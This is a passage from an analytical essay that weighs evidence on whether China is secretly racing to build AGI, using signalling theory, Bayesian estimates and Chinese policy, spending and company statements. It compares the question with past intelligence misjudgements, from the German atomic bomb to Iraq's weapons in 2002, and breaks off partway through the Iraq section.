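The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are messages a government sends on purpose, such as a promise of peace, and a dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are evidence that observers trust because they think a government would struggle to fake it, such as the number of warships in its yards.

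Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, whether or not they are true. In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make its messages more believable. It can sink costs by paying for something up front, as when it mobilises an army. Or it can tie its hands, as when a leader makes a public threat and would look weak if he backed down.

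Jervis and Fearon mostly had in mind governments that want to be believed. A government secretly racing to AGI would rather look relaxed, and might even give something up to look that way. The most useful evidence about China is therefore any action that would seriously set back a racing government, or that a government with no interest in AGI would have no reason to take.

Officials do not always look for that kind of evidence. *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how British officials judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union's under Carter and Reagan. She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their own impressions of the other side's leaders, and sometimes overlooked costly signals. Intelligence services paid most attention to the rival's military capabilities, which they had the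 staff and methods to measure. Similarly, a president might judge China's AI aims by how Xi Jinping seemed at a summit, while intelligence agencies judge them by how many chips China has.

How far a piece of evidence should change an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. Suppose an analyst starts at 50 per cent and then hears Chinese leaders pledge to lead the world in AI. A racing China would almost certainly make that pledge, but so would a China that only wanted a bigger technology industry. If the chances are 95 and 80 per cent, the new estimate is

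(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Suppose the analyst instead looks for signs that the state is gathering computing power in one place to train a giant model, and finds none. The table compares the two cases using illustrative probabilities.

| Evidence | Chance of it if China is racing | Chance of it if China is not racing | Estimate moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge to lead the world in AI | 95% | 80% | 54% |
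| No sign of centralised computing | 30% | 90% | 25% |

The pledge is very weak evidence, and repeating it adds little, because a government that makes it once will probably make it again whatever it is doing about AGI. An analyst who treated ten such pledges as independent evidence would mistakenly raise their estimate from 50 to 85 per cent.

### The plans

People disagree about whether the State Council's 2017 plan for AI mentions AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", a system that does many jobs instead of one. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025), a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, takes it to mean AGI. Johnson points to a line in the plan about mathematical models and theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence", and argues that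 Beijing has been moving towards AGI ever since. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* finds "general-purpose" the more convincing translation.

Beijing's spending is better evidence than the wording. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate from early 2025 between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic notes that the state spent only about $300 million on its much-advertised "AI megaproject", spread across dozens of small research projects. Microsoft invested more than three times as much in OpenAI in 2019. These figures are hard to reconcile with the "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" that Altman described to American officials in 2017.

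The same term came up again in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Believer in the ChinaTalk debate thinks the Politburo must have meant human-level AI, since everyone was talking about human-level AI at the time. But the Party usually follows a big announcement with explanations in its newspapers. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article that referred to the meeting contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described the general-purpose kind as still in its early stages. The industry ministry then listed it as a funding area together with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The ministry described projects to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips each, when American companies were building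 clusters of about 100,000.

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is the most detailed statement of what Beijing wants from AI. It sets targets for use, with smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Officials are to put AI into farming, elder care, factories, classrooms, public tenders and disaster warning. The research section calls for "multi-path technology exploration" and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which a country racing to AGI would need, but it sets no date or number for either.

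Johnson reads the initiative as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. This seems to go further than the text, because a country could meet the 90 per cent target with agents much like today's. He is more persuasive when he argues that Beijing sees wide use of AI and frontier research as helping each other. A government can want both, so its enthusiasm for AI in factories does not show that it is indifferent to AGI.

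The wording changed in March 2026, when China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. In it, the government promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation Qian quotes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out that the next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models". If the drafters meant two different things, the old reading of the first term as general-purpose AI is less plausible.

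Five-year plans also deserve more weight than speeches. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains that these plans shape budgets, regulations and the incentives of officials across the country. A government that put a false priority into its plan would therefore waste money and its officials' time.

But the sentence is a weak commitment. AI Safety in China notes that "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method, and that the term is still ambiguous. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may doubt that building ever larger models is the only way to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. The drafters wrote much more firmly about making China self-reliant in technology, calling for "extraordinary measures" to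 achieve it, above all in semiconductors.

Commentators have described the plan's approach to AI in opposite ways. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made 7 of the world's 28 best language models. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS shortly before the plan was adopted, describes an "all-in embrace" of AI. Both may be right, because Arcesati is referring to robots, self-reliance and the spread of AI through the economy, and a government can embrace all of these without hurrying towards AGI.

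Xi's speeches about AI vary with their audience. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, as Johnson reports. Fifteen months later, at a conference in Shanghai with many foreign guests, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and must always remain under human control. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded that week, host Jordan Schneider compares this speech with the one at Davos in January 2017, where Xi promised openness weeks before China put economic pressure on South Korea. Anyone who discounts the Shanghai speech should be equally careful with "win the advantage", a phrase that Chinese leaders could use about almost any industry.

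### Money and computers

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services rather than to build AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). By his figures, Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. That is about nine times as much per company per year.

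Part of the gap comes from limited resources, so it is weaker evidence against a race than it looks. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies also have much less capital. They may be trying as hard as they can with what they have. Chan himself says that constraints on chips and capital, as well as Beijing's priorities, have pushed Chinese companies towards other goals.

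The Skeptic in the ChinaTalk debate points out that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small data centres and left a lot of them underused. Export controls can explain why China has fewer chips than America, but not why nobody combined the available ones into large clusters. A government that believed AGI was a few years away and wanted to get there first would have had good reason to combine them.

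The evidence on this point has become less clear since then. According to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), China has started to link its computing resources into a single national grid. Officials say people should be able to use computing power as easily as they switch on a light. A grid that serves everyone and will take decades to finish is poorly suited to a crash programme, and chips in distant cities are hard to use together to train one model. Still, the grid would make it easier for the government to direct computing power to a favoured project later. An analyst might therefore estimate that, if China were racing, the chance of seeing no clear sign of centralised computing would be 60 per cent instead of 30. The estimate in the earlier example would then fall to 40 per cent instead of 25.

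China has something like a Manhattan Project for making chips, a comparison Chan uses for Beijing's effort to build a semiconductor supply chain that the United States cannot cut off. Chinese factories linked to Huawei and others aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy abroad. A country racing to AGI would want all this, but so would one that wanted to make phones, cars and missiles without American permission. Chan traces the urgency to American export controls, the first of which came years before ChatGPT.

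Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is more revealing. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), published by a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Chinese leaders are pressing AI companies to use domestic hardware. Chinese chips are slower and harder to program, so this policy slows the companies now in return for independence later. Schneider reasonably concludes that Beijing expects AI to develop over a long period, as it did with other goods it went without while learning to make them. A government that expected a decisive contest within two or three years would probably take every good chip it could get. But it might also fear that Washington would cut off the supply partway through, so the policy is better evidence against a short race than against a long one.

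China's state funding for AI is large but spread across many technologies. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in support over five years. A $138 billion national venture capital fund has robots and other "embodied" AI as a key target. The Believer in the ChinaTalk debate asks what could count as commitment if a trillion yuan does not. The Skeptic replies that the bank's money is also meant for robotics, new materials, biological manufacturing and low-flying aircraft, and that state banks prefer mature technologies to speculative ones. A large AI budget would be expected whether China is racing or pursuing the aims set out in the AI+ Initiative.

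Chan offers another interpretation of this spending in *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings essay from March 2026. He argues that Chinese developers are competing hard, but mostly to make models cheaper to run, to get more people to use them, and to put AI into robots, cars and other machines. This fits the state's spending well but the companies less well, because several of them say they want AGI.

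### What Chinese companies want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has had AGI as its long-term goal since its founding, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. The definition of AGI discussed there is modest, requiring only that a system reach the average human level across a wide range of abilities.

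Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went furthest. Early in 2025 he called AGI his company's ultimate goal. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, as Johnson reports. The attraction, Wu explained, is that about half of the world's economic output goes on wages, so a company that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world.

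Such statements are partly advertising. Qian notes that one of Zhipu's grander descriptions of AGI came in an interview just before the company sold shares to the public. Some rivals are less enthusiastic. Robin Li of Baidu said the best AI was far from AGI and nobody yet knew how to get there. But Alibaba is investing money as well as making statements, and its three-year investment is larger than its total capital spending over the previous ten years. Some of that money will pay for ordinary cloud services, which Alibaba could sell even if AGI never came.

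The companies' research is stronger evidence than their slogans, especially their work on AI that improves AI. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Qian observes that neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", which American laboratories use for AI that builds its successors. Analysts who search Chinese documents for American vocabulary will miss such work.

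By the autumn of 2026 Chinese developers were also talking about self-improving AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap with American companies in the field. In September, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (The Rundown AI, 2026) described a roadmap by 35 Chinese researchers that sets out five levels of self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements from late November, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

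The claim that "China" has no interest in AGI is wrong about an important part of the country, its AI laboratories. After the release of two very strong models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, a 2026 article in The Wire China argued that outsiders had mistaken Beijing's focus on economic growth for a lack of ambition in the laboratories.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. Johnson cites Wu's remark about superintelligence as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but Wu runs a company and does not speak for Beijing, just as Altman does not speak for Washington. The Party does have far more power over Alibaba than Washington has over OpenAI, but its use of that power against Alibaba and other technology companies between 2020 and 2022 shows that it can override companies' ambitions as well as adopt them.

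When ChinaTalk compared funding in early 2025, the Chinese state and big companies had also given the start-ups far less than their American counterparts had received. Zhipu had received $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot $1 billion from Alibaba, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. State-led funds invested more in Zhipu that March, but the amounts were of the same order of magnitude. Several start-ups would have been willing candidates if Beijing had wanted to fund a national champion in AGI.

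### A different route to AGI

The case against a race relies heavily on the contrast between building AGI and putting AI to use. Some Chinese scientists reject that contrast. They think language alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, and that a machine has to learn by acting in the physical world and observing the results.

Qian describes their plan as a loop. A model takes in images and sound as well as text, and learns to predict how the world will respond to an action. A robot carries out the action, and the result goes back into the model as training data. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began work in the 1980s on robots that learn this way, considers interaction with the physical world the last stage before AGI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, considers it crucial, though he expects large models to remain the core. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence,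 which the city government and two national ministries helped set up in 2020, takes a similar approach.

*Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, found the same idea at the scale of a city. Developers in Wuhan want to feed AI data from all human activity in the city instead of relying on internet text. They expect AGI to emerge as the system learns from its own use, so putting AI into the city's industries and government is part of the research.

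If this is what Beijing intends, robots in factories and agents in government offices are evidence of a race that outsiders have failed to recognise. An analyst who takes the idea seriously should treat the AI+ Initiative as weaker evidence that China isn't interested in AGI.

One reason not to conclude much more is that the scientists need the state's money, which gives them an obvious motive to describe their projects in the state's terms. Qian thinks they are doing this. In her account, the drive for AGI comes from the laboratories, which justify it by pointing to the AI+ Initiative, while officials who fund robots are probably thinking of China's shrinking workforce. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but doesn't believe that it is near and will change everything.

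The other reason is that robots gather experience slowly compared with software that rewrites itself, and Qian expects the Chinese loop to take far longer to close. On this path, China might want AGI very much and still give America little reason to skip safety tests this year. That would change if the physical route proved much quicker than the one American companies are taking, or if Chinese laboratories are taking both routes, as the work at MiniMax and Zhipu suggests.

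### Military use and secrecy

China's armed forces want AI. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI, unmanned systems and networks. This gives China's neighbours good reason to worry, but it reveals little about whether China is seeking AGI. An army can use AI to steer drones or sort satellite pictures without a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and the Pentagon was buying such tools long before anyone in Washington talked about superintelligence.

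Travel limits are more suggestive. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel freely. Governments restrict people's travel like this when they think those people have valuable knowledge. But the Journal also mentioned a fear that China would have even without an AGI programme, which is that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Chinese officials believe this happened when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018.

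A defender of the rival argument can say that all the evidence so far concerns what China does in the open. The chip programme shows that Beijing can keep a large technical secret for a while. Reuters revealed the Shenzhen prototype in December 2025 and reported that engineers had finished it early that year, some of them working under false names. In the *Kimi and Xi* podcast, Irene Zhang describes an official Chinese guideline from October 2025 that forbids government agencies to put secrets into AI models that are not cleared for them. She infers that cleared models exist. This would not be surprising, since American agencies use such models too, but it does mean that some Chinese government work on AI is hidden from the public.

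Outsiders would probably notice if a secret Chinese project took a large share of the country's chips, and they might notice if leading researchers stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals no longer carried research on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, have so far published detailed technical reports and given away many of their best models. A state determined to gain a decisive lead would have good reason to forbid this.

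Such signs would not reveal a small team looking for a better way to train models, and such a team can achieve more than before if AI now does much of the research. Openness could also end quickly. The *Kimi and Xi* podcast discusses a scenario in which Beijing takes over a laboratory that has made a breakthrough, keeps the strongest model and lets the company release a weaker one. Schneider and two of his colleagues each gave this a 15 per cent chance.

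### The state, the companies and the leadership

"China" covers at least three kinds of actor here, and the evidence about each is of different quality.

The evidence is best for the state's public policy. Beijing wants to lead in AI, spread it through the economy, use it in the army and make its own chips, and it has committed money and officials to all of these. It has also promised to explore AGI, but without a date, a budget or a known project to pool computing power for it. In a September 2025 essay in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke concluded that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They had found no sign of a major investment in a "Manhattan-type Project". Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", from the same year, argues the point at greater length. Both works said that China's leaders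 had yet to make AGI a national priority. That needs a small correction because the new Five-Year Plan, which came later, includes AGI, but only as something to explore, which is far short of making it a priority.

The evidence supports a different answer for the companies, because DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba say they want AGI, and by late 2026 several Chinese laboratories were working openly on AI that improves itself. They are certainly trying to catch up with American companies, but it is harder to say whether they are racing in the sense that matters here, which is giving up safety for speed. Lily Ottinger, who has visited some of them, says in the *Kimi and Xi* podcast that their researchers expect to make models exactly as safe as the law requires. Many American companies are also tempted to do no more than that.

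Little is known about what Xi and the other leaders privately believe, but they have at least heard the case for AGI. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who regards AGI as machines that can perceive and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session Xi chaired. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that most influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods would be enough. Advisers' opinions are useful evidence about what leaders hear, but leaders may listen to some advisers more than others, or change their minds.

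The newest evidence suggests that official attitudes are shifting. In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might pursue unexpected aims and endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers this the strongest warning of its kind in a publication of such standing. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. There are other signs of concern. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers describe. After meeting Xi in November, President Trump announced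 that the two had agreed on joint guardrails for AI.

The *Qiushi* article weakens the argument that China cannot be racing because its leaders have never taken superintelligence seriously. But believing in an intelligence explosion gives people more reason both to want to be first and to want nobody to start one. American company leaders who hold this belief have drawn both conclusions, sometimes in the same essay. An analyst who thinks the article was equally likely to appear whether China was racing or being cautious should not change their estimate of the probability that it is racing.

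China's AI policy has changed direction before. A history by Sheehan and Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides it into a period of heavy investment and light rules from 2017, a crackdown on technology companies from 2020, a period of looser rules and catching up from 2022, and a "Crossroads Era" that began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025. They warn that Beijing's next moves have become harder than ever to predict. A finding that China was not racing in one year is therefore weak evidence of whether it will be racing two years later.

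The ChinaTalk debate judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. It said that warning signs would be the Chinese government or its major investors starting to centralise resources radically, and a change in the tone of their public statements. By early December 2026 the tone had begun to change in the Five-Year Plan and in *Qiushi*, but there was still no public evidence that anyone had gathered the country's chips for a single attempt at AGI.

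## How earlier claims about rivals' weapons turned out

Nobody outside China can yet be sure whether its government has a secret AGI programme. But governments have made similar claims about other rivals' weapons, and historians can now compare what those governments believed with what the rivals were doing. Much of the record comes from National Intelligence Estimates, which are the joint judgements of American intelligence agencies. Many of these estimates are now public.

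### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb possible. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that an institute in Berlin was repeating American experiments.

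This evidence was weak, but Einstein asked for little, and the government's first grant was only $6,000. The much larger Manhattan Project came later, after British scientists worked out in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they never built an industrial project like the American one. The Allies did not know this. Many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the museum. HistoryNet adds that after Allied attacks, the Germans had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for reactors.

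General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team of officers and scientists, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies and find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 the team captured papers at the University of Strasbourg, and its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon. Goudsmit later wrote that when he told an officer it was good that America would not have to use its own bomb, the officer replied that America would use such a weapon if it had one.

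The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote 40 years later, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

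Rotblat also asked why the others had stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to know whether the theory was right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had played no part in the original argument for building the bomb.

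It was reasonable to start the atomic bomb project out of fear of Germany, given what people knew in 1941. But nobody had said beforehand what evidence about Germany would justify stopping, and by the time that evidence arrived, the project had other purposes. An AI company that says it is building AGI because of China could avoid this problem by stating in advance which findings about China would make it slow down.

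### The Soviet bomb

American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. According to War on the Rocks, Groves predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and President Truman thought they would never build one. In July 1948, CIA analysts wrote that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but most likely in mid-1953 (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, and three weeks later CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date (Burr, 2009).

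The analysts had ignored good evidence. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that they relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little usable uranium. Then a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody could think of a use for so much pure calcium except extracting uranium metal from ore, and each month's supply was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium.

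The analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large reactors. They decided that the Soviets lacked the ore to run a project of that size, but the Soviets were mining uranium in the Urals.

In June 1947 the analysts had also worked out a worst case, in which the Soviets advanced as fast as the Americans had and got a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet bomb came four months before that date. Even a worst-case estimate depends on assumptions, which can be too optimistic.

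The government had not relied on the forecasts alone. In 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had told the air force to set up a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. On 3 September 1949 filters on an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust. It was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes. The flights could begin without proof that a Soviet bomb was near, because they were worth having either way.

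According to Burr, the Soviet test helped prompt NSC 68, a policy paper that called for a massive increase in military spending, and made Stalin bolder about supporting North Korea's invasion of the South. But those were mostly effects of the bomb, and a better forecast would not have stopped the Soviets from building it. The mistaken forecast itself left America with less time to prepare.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

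At a 1955 air display, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred that the Soviets might have up to 40 (the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*).

The following March, American analysts forecast 400 Bisons and 300 bombers of another type, the Bear, by mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). They admitted that their evidence was incomplete "and sometimes even fragmentary", and filled the gaps by asking what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that the Soviets would want to destroy America's nuclear forces and could not yet rely on missiles, so they would build a large bomber force.

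In the summer of 1956 the CIA's new U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The C&E Museum reports that the White House could then refuse the air force's requests for more B-52s to catch up with the Soviets. But the government had to keep the photographs secret, so the argument went on in Congress. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a note by the president's son, records that in 1957 analysts expected the Soviets to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, and that in 1958 they lowered the forecast to 100 to 200.

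By then officials were worrying about missiles. In the second half of 1957 the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Garthoff points out in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that earlier estimates had been fairly accurate about when the first Soviet missiles would enter service. After Sputnik the analysts panicked and moved the predicted date two or three years earlier.

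| Weapon | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 by mid-1959 (made in 1956) | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by mid-1961 (made in 1957) | 4 in 1961 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 140–200 by mid-1961 (made in 1960) | 4 in 1961 |
| Intercontinental missiles | Up to 700 by mid-1963 (made in 1960) | About 105–120 in October 1963 |

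The actual numbers come from Garthoff, except the last, which is an estimate in State Department records.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) is a frank account of how this happened. Analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. Sherman Kent, who led the work on the estimates, noted in early 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the threat was too serious to leave them out. The analysts also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none.

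That decision was defensible, since the photographs could cover only a small part of the Soviet Union and would probably have missed many sites. But finding nothing was not evidence that the Soviets had 200 missiles, so the analysts had to base that figure on their beliefs about what Soviet leaders would want.

People with different beliefs reached very different figures. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the earlier forecasts of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 as 200 from the air force, 150 from the CIA, and 50 from the army and navy. When the Soviets stopped testing for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the air force took it as a sign that they had finished the missile and were deploying it. The other services and the CIA correctly suspected technical trouble. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, forecast these missiles better than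 the Americans did, though they did badly on shorter-range ones.

New evidence was slow to change the official forecast. In April 1960 a working group from several agencies reported that the only operational site it could identify was the Soviet test range. The forecast was still much the same in November, when John F. Kennedy won an election in which he had made the missile gap an issue. The forecast fell sharply only in 1961, mainly because of satellite photographs. In September, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) reported the first positive identification of missile bases and cut the estimated number of launchers to between 10 and 25.

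The American build-up continued after the claim of a missile gap was disproved. Kennedy had already sped up the missile programmes, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, said that America would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

### Team B

Later in the 1960s analysts made the reverse mistake. They did not realise how much Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice to match or exceed America's missile force, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. By the mid-1970s critics were saying that the agencies always underestimated Moscow.

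In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts known as Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, examine the secret evidence. Its task, quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested. A competent advocate can make a good case for most things, and nobody asked another team to argue that Soviet aims were more modest. Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues admit that they had too little time and that their report has flaws.

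The best-known flaw in Team B's report concerns submarines. Navies mostly find them by listening, and the Soviets had spent heavily on looking for another way. Team B found no sign that the Soviets had deployed such a system. It considered this hard to understand, and suggested that they might already have deployed one that the Americans had not noticed.

The spending was evidence that the Soviets wanted such a system, but the failure to find one could not be evidence that they had it, because an unsuccessful search never makes a thing more likely to exist. None came to light when the Soviet Union fell. Team B also predicted about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, puts the actual number at 235.

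Even so, some intelligence officers thought that Team B had a point. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a staff paper published by the CIA, calls the charge of constant underestimation "far too simplistic", but agrees that the agencies had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The exercise also divided politicians. Three senators added their own views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's study, *The National Intelligence Estimates-A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives*. Several members of Team B later worked for Ronald Reagan, who greatly increased military spending, though he might well have done so without their report.

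### Biopreparat

While Team B was speculating about submarines, the Soviet Union was hiding a real biological weapons programme. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme, which prepared diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

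The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections, so anyone who suspected cheating had to find their own proof. In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The US government suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible, but a team he led to the city in 1992 proved that the anthrax had come from a military site.

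American officials had also damaged their own credibility. In 1981 they accused the Soviets and their allies of spraying a poison called yellow rain in South-East Asia. Meselson and others argued that the yellow spots taken for poison were bee droppings, and they were probably right. People who doubted the government about yellow rain had some reason to doubt it about Sverdlovsk too.

Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when insiders talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

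Alibek wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had believed America had a secret biological weapons programme too. President Nixon had given up such weapons in 1969, but the Soviet scientists thought his announcement was a trick, and the lack of evidence for an American programme did not change their minds. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons work. He says his superiors wanted a report claiming the opposite, and that he resigned soon afterwards.

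As a defector, Alibek had an obvious motive to say that he was deceived. But Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet programme gives another reason why his belief in a secret American programme might have been sincere: American intelligence fed Moscow false information about such work. If Alibek is right, the West underestimated the Soviet programme, and Soviet scientists justified it to themselves because they thought the American one was larger than it was.

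### Iraq in 1990 and in 2002

In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. According to the *Case Study* by the presidential WMD Commission, which Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led, this surprise strongly affected analysts for the next decade, and they did not want Iraq to fool them again.

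In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They also said it had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. These claims became the main public case for the invasion of March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no stocks of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical ones.

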